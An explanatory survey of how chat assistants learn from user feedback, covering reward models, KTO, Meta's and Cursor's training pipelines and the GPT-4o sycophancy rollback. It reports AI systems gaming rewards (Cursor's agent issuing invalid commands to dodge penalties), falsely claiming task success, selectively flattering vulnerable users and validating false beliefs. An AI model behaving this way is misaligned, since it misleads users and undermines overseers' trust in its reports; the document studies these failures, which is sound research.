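Preferences are harder to learn when users only react to what the assistant does and never state a rule. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four people who each used a personal assistant for 99 sessions over four months. Their preferences, about things such as tone and when to ask permission, could differ between work and home and sometimes changed. Memory systems that searched past conversations chose the right behaviour no more often than an assistant without memory. A system that kept notes in files did better, but it also applied preferences where they didn't belong, as if someone who is informal with one person would also want to be informal with clients.

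An agent's notes about a user can also become outdated. In experiments reported in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), an agent that learned only by asking questions before acting avoided many early mistakes. But once it had written confident notes, it stopped asking and rarely noticed when the user's preferences had changed. An agent that accepted corrections after acting made more mistakes at first but replaced its outdated notes. Even a system that asks good questions therefore needs a way for users to correct it later.

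### Feedback in ordinary conversation

Most chatbot users never open a memory page, but many correct the assistant in their next message. Researchers usually sort such messages into five categories, and all five fit Priya's email.

| Category | What Priya might write |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "I wanted a note about the move to Thursday" |
| Pointing out an error, with the fix | "It's Thursday, not Tuesday" |
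| Pointing out an error, without the fix | "That's the wrong day" |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure about the day?" |
| Praise | "Perfect, thanks" |

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from LMSYS, where people were mostly trying out chatbots, and WildChat, where people used one for everyday tasks. Later in the conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, most of it negative. These proportions may be too high for chatbots in general, because an earlier study had selected the LMSYS conversations for their feedback.

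This feedback is much harder to find automatically. The language model that Liu and colleagues used as a detector found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The categories also vary between studies. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as asking for clarification, whereas the later study described below uses that category for expressions of doubt.

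Praise can also mislead. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised the chatbot for going along with a request it should have refused. Training a model to repeat every praised answer would encourage it to comply with such requests.

### The dispute over its value

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of negative feedback could improve a model. For each answer that had drawn a complaint, a stronger model wrote two replacements, one based on the original request alone and the other on the request, the rejected answer and the complaint. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 replacements of each kind and compared the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions. WildBench has longer and more complex questions, and the researchers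 used 500 of them.

| Source of conversations and model trained | MT-Bench, request alone | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request alone | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four cases but lowered the WildBench score in all four. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests are detailed and clear. The training taught the models to answer the first request in a way that suited a complaint the user had not yet made. This may help when a request is vague, but when the instructions are complete, guessing at unstated wishes can make the model depart from the instructions. The poor detector may also have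 contributed, since some of the messages it labelled as complaints were probably ordinary ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such feedback is valuable and that the usual evaluations fail to show this. Without training any models, they had the large Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B revise each faulty answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without. They then used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge whether each revision had resolved the issue.

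The researchers used two datasets. For the first, they planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, so they knew exactly what was wrong. There were four kinds of error, including swapping cause and effect and removing an essential detail. The second dataset contained 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations.

| Share of issues resolved | Without feedback | With feedback |
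|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49% | 81% |
| Real feedback, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real feedback, small model | 26% | 53% |

Even vague feedback helped with the planted errors. Feedback that included the fix raised the share of errors resolved by about 9 points for the large model and 32 for the small one. Pointing out the problem without the fix raised it by about 6 and 17 points, and saying only that the answer was wrong raised it by about 3 and 10.

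The researchers then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions side by side without seeing the feedback, much as many evaluations do. They focused on cases where only the revision made with feedback had resolved the issue. When the feedback was real, Gemini preferred that revision in 54% of the small model's 274 such cases and 34% of the large model's 215, where it mostly chose the revision that still had the problem.

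The judge could recognise errors. When it compared the original answers with copies that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. But revisions made without feedback more often changed the tone or layout, and the researchers conclude that this polish swayed the judge. The judge also struggled most with errors that a model of similar ability had failed to fix unaided, possibly because a model that misses a mistake when revising also misses it when judging.

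The results for planted errors are much stronger than those for real feedback. The researchers compared automatic and human decisions about whether an issue had been resolved, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real feedback, based on 63 cases. Both the rise from 70% to 89% and the choice of decisive cases depend on the automatic decisions. In some of the 215 cases, the judge may have been right to prefer the other revision. The test also favours revisions made with feedback, because it checks whether an answer dealt with a complaint that only one version of the reviser saw. If the user's complaint was mistaken, a revision could pass by making a correct answer wrong.

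Even so, the planted errors show that feedback can help a model fix mistakes it would otherwise miss, and that a side-by-side judge can overlook the improvement. This casts doubt on one part of Liu and colleagues' study, in which an automatic scorer compared replacements written with and without the user's complaint. The scorer preferred the one written with the complaint in only 19% of LMSYS cases when it wasn't given the complaint, and in 48% when it was. The WildBench results are harder to dismiss because, although they also came from an automatic judge, they concern how trained models answered new questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but have not tested this. Their evidence supports using feedback to correct a response immediately, but its value for lasting change remains unsettled.

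### One user's preference or everyone's error

Whether a model should learn from a correction also depends on whom the correction applies to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The new recipe is better for that person, but a model that learned from the exchange might give vegan recipes to everyone who asked for pasta. A correction that adds a missing ingredient, by contrast, applies to anyone who follows the recipe.

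They had a language model sort real feedback in this way, and it classified 47.9% as feedback that would improve the answer for other people asking the same question. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions, considered 86% correct and 7% incorrect, and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. By this estimate, about half of the complaints in conversations should at most be added to that one user's profile. Liu and colleagues left for future work the question of whose preferences to follow, so their training data may have mixed one person's wishes with errors that affect everyone.

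Edits are harder to sort because one edit can both fix a mistake and express a preference. When Priya changed Tuesday to Thursday, she fixed something that would have been wrong for anyone making the same request. When she changed "Dear" to "Hi", she expressed a preference about emails to a colleague. A developer who used the whole edit to train a shared model would push it towards informal emails for everyone, including people who write mostly to clients.

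Some corrections can be sorted only by looking at many users' replies together. When one person writes "Make it shorter", it is a matter of taste, and the sorting instructions that Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave their model list it as an example of subjective feedback. But if most people who ask a certain question reply this way, the answer is probably too long for almost everyone.

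## How corrections are turned into training data

If thousands of people ask a chatbot to shorten the same kind of answer, its developer can train the next version of the shared model to write shorter ones. The raw logs need processing first because they contain private details, mistaken complaints and many near-identical chats, and most messages contain no judgement of the chatbot's answers.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's whole process for turning logs into a new model. The models play the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Suppose Leo asks a question of a character described as a gruff chess coach. The coach answers with a cheerful lecture, and Leo presses thumbs-down.

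### From the log to the annotator

Meta first filters the logs for privacy and safety, which should keep details such as a user's phone number out of the training data. Software then converts the remaining messages into embeddings, groups similar ones and drops near-duplicates. Finally, Meta adjusts the sample so that at least 10% of it is opening exchanges and no character supplies more than 3% of the conversations.

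If Leo's chat is kept, it goes to trained annotators, who see the character's description, the conversation and one or more possible answers. They may rank the answers by how engaging they are, rewrite a poor one, or say whether an answer was a needless refusal or a stock phrase. These judgements are the annotators' own, and Meta does not list Leo's thumbs-down among the things they are shown. Meta also discards some pairs of answers that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the next stage doesn't simply learn to favour long or decorated answers.

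Developers who train on users' judgments also need to catch feedback that is wrong. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade users' satisfaction from their next message in real chats, which produced about 186,000 usable examples. Some users had complained when the chatbot rightly refused a request. The researchers found about 572 of these complaints, roughly 0.3% of the data, and corrected their labels before using the examples to train a model that scores answers. On a benchmark of sensitive requests, the scoring model correctly preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. But on harmless requests, where it should have preferred the helpful answer, the corrections reduced its accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%.

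### Learning from pairs

Annotators can't score every answer a model produces in training, so developers fit a reward model, which predicts people's judgements and supplies the reward signal in their place. The usual method for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

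loss = −ln(probability given to the answer the annotator chose)

The loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and training reduces it. Suppose the reward model scores a gruff reply from the chess coach at 1.2 and the cheerful lecture at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the gruff reply. If the annotator does prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31.

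Training then moves the two scores apart or together in proportion to the error, as it did with the spam filter. It does this by adjusting the reward model's weights, but the effect is easier to see on the scores, so this example updates them directly, with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Annotator chooses | Loss | New scores | New chance of preferring the gruff reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gruff reply | 0.31 | 1.33 and 0.07 | 78% |
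| The cheerful lecture | 1.31 | 0.83 and 0.57 | 57% |

Only the difference between two scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, and a score means little when compared with scores for other conversations. Meta had this problem when it looked for conversations that its chat model handled badly. Choosing those with the lowest average scores picked four times too many romantic and role-play chats, because long conversations scored lower whatever their quality. The team instead generated several answers to each message and chose the messages whose answers' scores varied most.

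### Learning from lone thumbs

Leo rated one answer, so there is no second score to subtract. A developer can instead train a classifier to predict whether a user will press a button. Meta's thumbs-up classifier converts a score into a probability, p, with the same formula as the spam filter, and its loss is:

loss = −[s × ln p + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)]

Here s is 1 if the user pressed thumbs-up and 0 if not. A score of −2 gives a 12% chance of a thumbs-up. The loss is 2.13 if the user presses thumbs-up and 0.13 if not. Leo's thumbs-down is recorded as 0, and so is the response of someone who liked the answer but moved on without rating it.

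Rare signals cause a further problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict "love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages from the Meta AI assistant. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so a classifier that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time. The researchers therefore raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%. If they sampled at random within the messages with hearts and within those without, this would multiply the apparent odds of a heart by 111. An answer with a predicted chance of 50% would then have an actual chance of about 0.9%. The answers would still be ranked in the same order, which is what matters for training.

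Unlike a side-by-side choice, a lone thumbs-down may reflect a hard question or an earlier mistake in the conversation. To measure how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired judgements, randomly discarded one answer from each pair and labelled the rest good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. The labels came from a research dataset, so the test doesn't cover the selection bias in volunteered ratings.

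Developers can also skip the reward model and train the chat model on the judgements themselves. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this, but it needs pairs. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed, works with lone thumbs. It takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO assigns each answer a value:

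r = ln(probability of the answer in the new model / probability in the original model)

value of a liked answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r − z)))

value of a disliked answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(z − r)))

Training adjusts the model to raise these values. The reference point, z, estimates how far the new model has drifted from the original overall, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. If training makes a liked answer more likely only by changing the model broadly, z rises along with r and the value doesn't improve.

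The curve is steepest in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. When β(r − z) is 4 or −4, an answer has about a fourteenth of the influence it has at 0. A rating that sharply contradicts what the model has learned therefore has little effect on training. This helps when someone gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down by accident, but it can also suppress a rating that is surprising and correct.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO works well with imbalanced data. After they discarded 90% of the good answers, leaving one for every ten bad ones, a model trained with KTO still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs. They recommend giving the good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. In the earlier example, where 4,750 of the 5,750 ratings were positive, each thumbs-down would count about 3.2 to 4.75 times as much as a thumbs-up.

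*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes KTO as a method in which a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect than a thumbs-up, because people feel losses more than gains. That fits the theory behind the method's name, but the original experiments mostly favoured putting slightly more weight on good answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest putting more weight on bad answers for tasks such as preventing toxic output. Researchers still build on the method, as in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026).

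### Updating the model and testing it on live traffic

To train its chat models, Meta used a model to generate several answers to each sampled user message and scored them with a reward model. It kept the highest-scoring answer as a training example if the score passed a threshold. After training on these examples, Meta used a little direct preference optimization (DPO) for urgent fixes to safety and style, then reinforcement learning with annotators' preferences as the main source of reward.

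Meta produced 15 generations of the model between January 2024 and April 2025, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024. It tested each of the other eight on randomly chosen users for seven days, typically giving the new model and the current one 10% of traffic each. It measured breadth, or how regularly people engaged with the characters over the week, and depth, or how much people engaged if they did so at all.

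Seven of the eight models beat the baseline on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the improvement came from new features, such as characters that send pictures unprompted, rather than from better training.

Version 12 was the exception, with breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth down 2.9%. Yet the reward model had scored version 12's answers to user messages higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%. On messages from Meta's internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. Reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards answers that scored well without being more engaging. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%.

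These tests measured engagement, which is not the same as helping people. Someone may keep chatting because they enjoy the character's company, find it hard to stop, or have to repeat a question. Depth also excludes people who didn't engage, so it could rise if light users gave up. Other results were mixed. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8, but version 7 scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, against 68.0% for the general model it started from.

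### Why Meta did not train directly on user signals

Nie and colleagues built classifiers to predict five user signals: continuing the chat within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only the predictions of continuing and thumbs-up, which tended to match the annotators' reward model in ranking versions, and used them only as extra scores for choosing among candidate answers. They concluded that user signals were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

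Users often give feedback late in a conversation. If the chess coach asks "Are you playing White or Black?" and then gives good advice, Leo will probably rate only the advice. A classifier trained on such ratings favours long answers over clarifying questions, even when the question made the good advice possible.

People also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when messages such as "have a good night" are common. The classifier then gives high scores to pleasantries and flattery, which encourages sycophancy.

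The share of positive ratings varies widely between uses. Suppose 90% of ratings for romantic role-play are positive, but only 60% for generated images. A classifier could predict ratings fairly well by recognising role-play, without learning what makes one role-play answer better than another.

Sentiment also carries over from earlier turns, so a user who has enjoyed the last ten minutes may reward a mediocre reply. The classifiers give this earlier mood too much weight relative to the reply itself.

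Han and colleagues, also at Meta, did train directly on a user signal, but combined predicted hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested two versions against a baseline, with at least a million user prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
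| 0.1 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. That interval is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one person may have sent many of them.

The rise in "bye" shows the end-of-chat problem in a deployed product. Messages containing the word had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason. The classifier was more dependable as a test than as a training signal. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained to win hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts users gave.

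### Coding assistants

Programmers' choices avoid several of these problems. When the code editor Cursor suggests a change, the user presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing. Each choice gives feedback on one suggestion within seconds, without the user having to volunteer a rating.

In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how Cursor trains on these choices. The system handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward signal, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

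0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. Training therefore teaches the model to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The method needs data on whether users accept the current model's suggestions, so Cursor keeps releasing new versions to users. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

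The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250. The new one would make 790, and users would accept about 253. Programmers would get roughly as many useful suggestions, with about 210 fewer interruptions.

Other developers filter the model's output instead of changing the model. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) proposes a filter that runs before the editor displays a suggestion and uses the programmer's habits and current project to estimate whether they will accept it.

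A rejection is less clear than an acceptance. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes RLinf's open-source imitation of Cursor's method, in which the software records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It therefore records a good suggestion as rejected if the user spends eleven seconds studying it.

Acceptance rates can also be misleading. GitHub originally tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, but found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code. A model announced in October 2025 raised that measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

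Cursor has extended its method to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that they could release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Cursor's agent twice learned to increase its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue one when it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is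 harder to sustain with real users, who notice when work isn't done. That depends on the reward capturing what users notice, which it didn't fully do in either case.

### What users add and what annotators add

Users bring tasks that an annotation team would not think of, in proportions that match how people use the product. Meta tested the value of this by training the same model on recent user messages and, for comparison, on messages sent to older versions. The recent messages produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This benefit came from users' conversations, although annotators made the main judgements.

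Users are also more varied than a small team. When Peng and colleagues compared datasets of the same size, reward models trained on feedback from ten times as many people were consistently better. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model outscored much larger conventional ones on a test for bias towards style over accuracy, but trailed most of them on another standard benchmark. The feedback cost almost nothing to collect because people gave it while doing something else.

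With paid annotation, the developer decides which answers people judge and by what standard. GitHub needed this control for the Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. Finished code changes were poor training data because they left out abandoned attempts and moments when the model should have suggested nothing. GitHub instead recorded internal volunteers' editing sessions and found that a smaller, carefully selected set produced better models than a larger one. It still relied on ordinary users to choose between finished models. Nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the existing model before one passed a live test in November 2025.

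Annotators disagree about what is engaging, so hiring them isn't enough to make labels consistent. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair of answers. When they tested a reward model against one randomly chosen judgement per pair, training appeared to raise its accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three people agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Training on single judgements worked about as well as training on unanimous ones, so collecting several judgements per pair was most useful for testing.

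Paid judgements also go out of date. A reward model trained on annotations up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of the choices in September's batch but only 57.2% in October's. Random guessing would get 50%. Meta had to keep paying for new annotations as its product changed, while Cursor gets new judgements whenever people write code.

Annotators can sometimes check things that users can't see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated small agents that trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased their users. In one set of shopping tasks, the software that interpreted users' reactions wrongly counted polite thanks as success, and three of five agents collapsed after learning from their own failures. In a customer-service test, the software classified the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which customers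 had thanked the agent. The simulated customers saw only the conversation, not the database that showed whether the agent had done what they asked. A paid annotator with access to that database could have caught the failures.

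## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

The customers in Kongsilp's simulation thanked agents that had failed them. Ratings from real users can mislead in the same way, because developers need to know whether an answer helped the user, and ratings measure whether the user liked it. The two usually agree, but when they differ, training on approval teaches a model to give answers that people like and would be better off without.

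### Why people like answers that don't serve them

Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job to open a café. The honest answer is that her savings will cover the rent for only four months, but the chatbot could flatter her by calling the plan inspired. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why a user like Nadia might reward the flattering answer.

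People tend to favour responses that support what they already believe. A model trained on their ratings can develop sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

People also rate too early. Nadia presses thumbs-up within a minute, but the rent money runs out four months later. Current training methods mostly reward the immediate result, so the later harm has no effect on the model.

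Users also can't see everything an assistant does. If Nadia asks it to book a market stall and the booking fails, she will still thank it for a message claiming success, because she won't know there is no stall until she turns up. Some users may also rate responses strategically to push a model towards harmful behaviour.

Most of these ratings are sincere, so filtering out careless or dishonest ones won't close the gap. Collecting more ratings won't close it either, because many people share the same tastes and blind spots.

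### How much weight approval can carry

Developers rarely train a chatbot on approval alone. They combine it with other rewards, and the result depends on the weights. Suppose the main reward, which covers accuracy and helpfulness, gives Nadia's honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Predicted user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the share of the weight that approval carries, the totals are:

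honest answer = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer = 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The totals are equal when w is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher. At 44% it leads by less than 0.01, but reinforcement learning shifts a model towards whichever answer scores higher, so a small lead can eventually change most of the model's answers.

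Flattery can also start to win if the developer keeps the weight on approval the same but reduces the weight on a reward that favours the honest answer. If the main reward has 60% of the weight and approval has 40%, the honest answer wins. The developer then adds a reward for up-to-date information and takes its 10% from the main reward. Both answers score the same on the new reward, but the other two rewards now contribute 0.60 to the honest answer and 0.61 to the flattering one, so the flattering answer wins.

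### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI believes something similar happened to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data.

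Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and has experienced staff chat with the new model. It also gives the model to a small number of users and compares their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those for the current model. The automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the staff testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it.

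Users had responded well to the update, so OpenAI launched it despite the testers' unease. It has since called this decision "the wrong call".

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted many examples of excessive praise on social media. A reporter for Fortune (2025) asked ChatGPT for feedback on outline ideas, and it called the material "amazing" and "a game-changer". The reporter enjoyed this at first, then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for people in distress.

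By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The thumbs signal was probably only part of the cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believes these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company did not publish the weights or compare versions with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

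Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* presents the episode as a case of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in how its developer measures success. It argues that ChatGPT learned to please customers immediately instead of helping them. OpenAI's account supports this only as a likely explanation.

The test on users was weak evidence for a different reason. It counted thumbs ratings, and the update had trained the model partly to earn good ones, so the model should do well on the test whether or not its answers had improved. The expert testers' unease was less precise, but it was independent of the training signal.

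OpenAI promised several changes after the rollback:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- Problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, even when the test on users looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some models would go through an extra trial with users who volunteered to give feedback.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

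The list does not include ending the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. OpenAI still described the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

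Later models were less sycophantic by OpenAI's own measurements. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article from October 2026, reports that sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5 in targeted tests. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These figures don't show which of OpenAI's changes caused the drop.

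### An earlier warning from simulated users

Williams and colleagues had warned about training on user feedback a year earlier. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model predicted how those users would rate the conversation. They then trained the chat model on the best- and worst-rated conversations using KTO, the method for learning from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

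| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage the urge, even with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something risky, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
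| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large as the Llama model.

The researchers' most important experiment addressed the objection that few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. In simulated conversations about personal problems, they made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour among the 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes called no one gullible, as long as they distinguished the two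 groups in some other way.

A calculation shows why this is hard to notice. Suppose 98% of users rate honest advice 0.9 and flattery 0.5, and the other 2% do the reverse.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Flatters everyone | 0.508 |
| Is honest with everyone | 0.892 |
| Flatters only the 2% | 0.900 |

A model that had to treat all users alike would do best by being honest. If it can tell users apart, it gains a further 0.008 by flattering the few who reward flattery, which would look like a small improvement on a chart of average ratings.

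Paid annotators have some of the same weaknesses as users, but the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages, and any memory the product keeps, reveal much more about what that person wants to hear.

Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Even when every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, training often did not change the models' scores for sycophancy or toxic language. When only 2% of users did, the scores matched those of the original model. The tests did not include the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

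Williams and colleagues then tried two kinds of safeguard. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. The models' scores on safety tests improved, however, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

They also had a stronger language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was best in every setting. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter caught most of the obvious harm, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming success, but it learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.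 The filter was less likely to flag this, and a traveller would be less likely to discover it.

These results show how training on a certain kind of feedback affects a model, but not how common that feedback is. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers, and they acknowledge that the setting about risky choices was unrealistic. They did not test real users because repeated releases would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human annotators' judgements led models to mislead those annotators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism, but not the more alarming finding about vulnerable users.

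The later GPT-4o episode suggests that approval data can help make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic, but OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out particular users.

### How real users rate potentially harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence of what real people reward, which simulations can't show. It looked for conversations with Claude that could disempower users, that is, lead them to false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. For example, a user might ask whether their partner is manipulative. Claude might agree without hearing the other side, then write an angry message for the user to send.

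The researchers used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for borrowed value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for actions in about 1 in 6,000. Sycophantic validation was the most common route to a false belief. For example, Claude replied "CONFIRMED" to a user's theory that others were persecuting them. Users usually asked for this help, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely objected to the answers.

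The researchers then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated and compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement against their own values | Below average |
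| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Below average |

The pattern fits the idea that people rate too early. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say they regretted it or that "it wasn't me". But the low ratings in the last two rows are partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The method would also miss users who regretted a message but never told Claude.

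The users who adopted false beliefs are more worrying for a developer. Most of them expressed no regret, and some had ended relationships or lost money. A person who still believes a false theory has no reason to rate the conversation badly, even months later.

The higher ratings don't prove that users preferred the potentially harmful answers. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because people who seek relationship advice rate more generously than people who need help with code.

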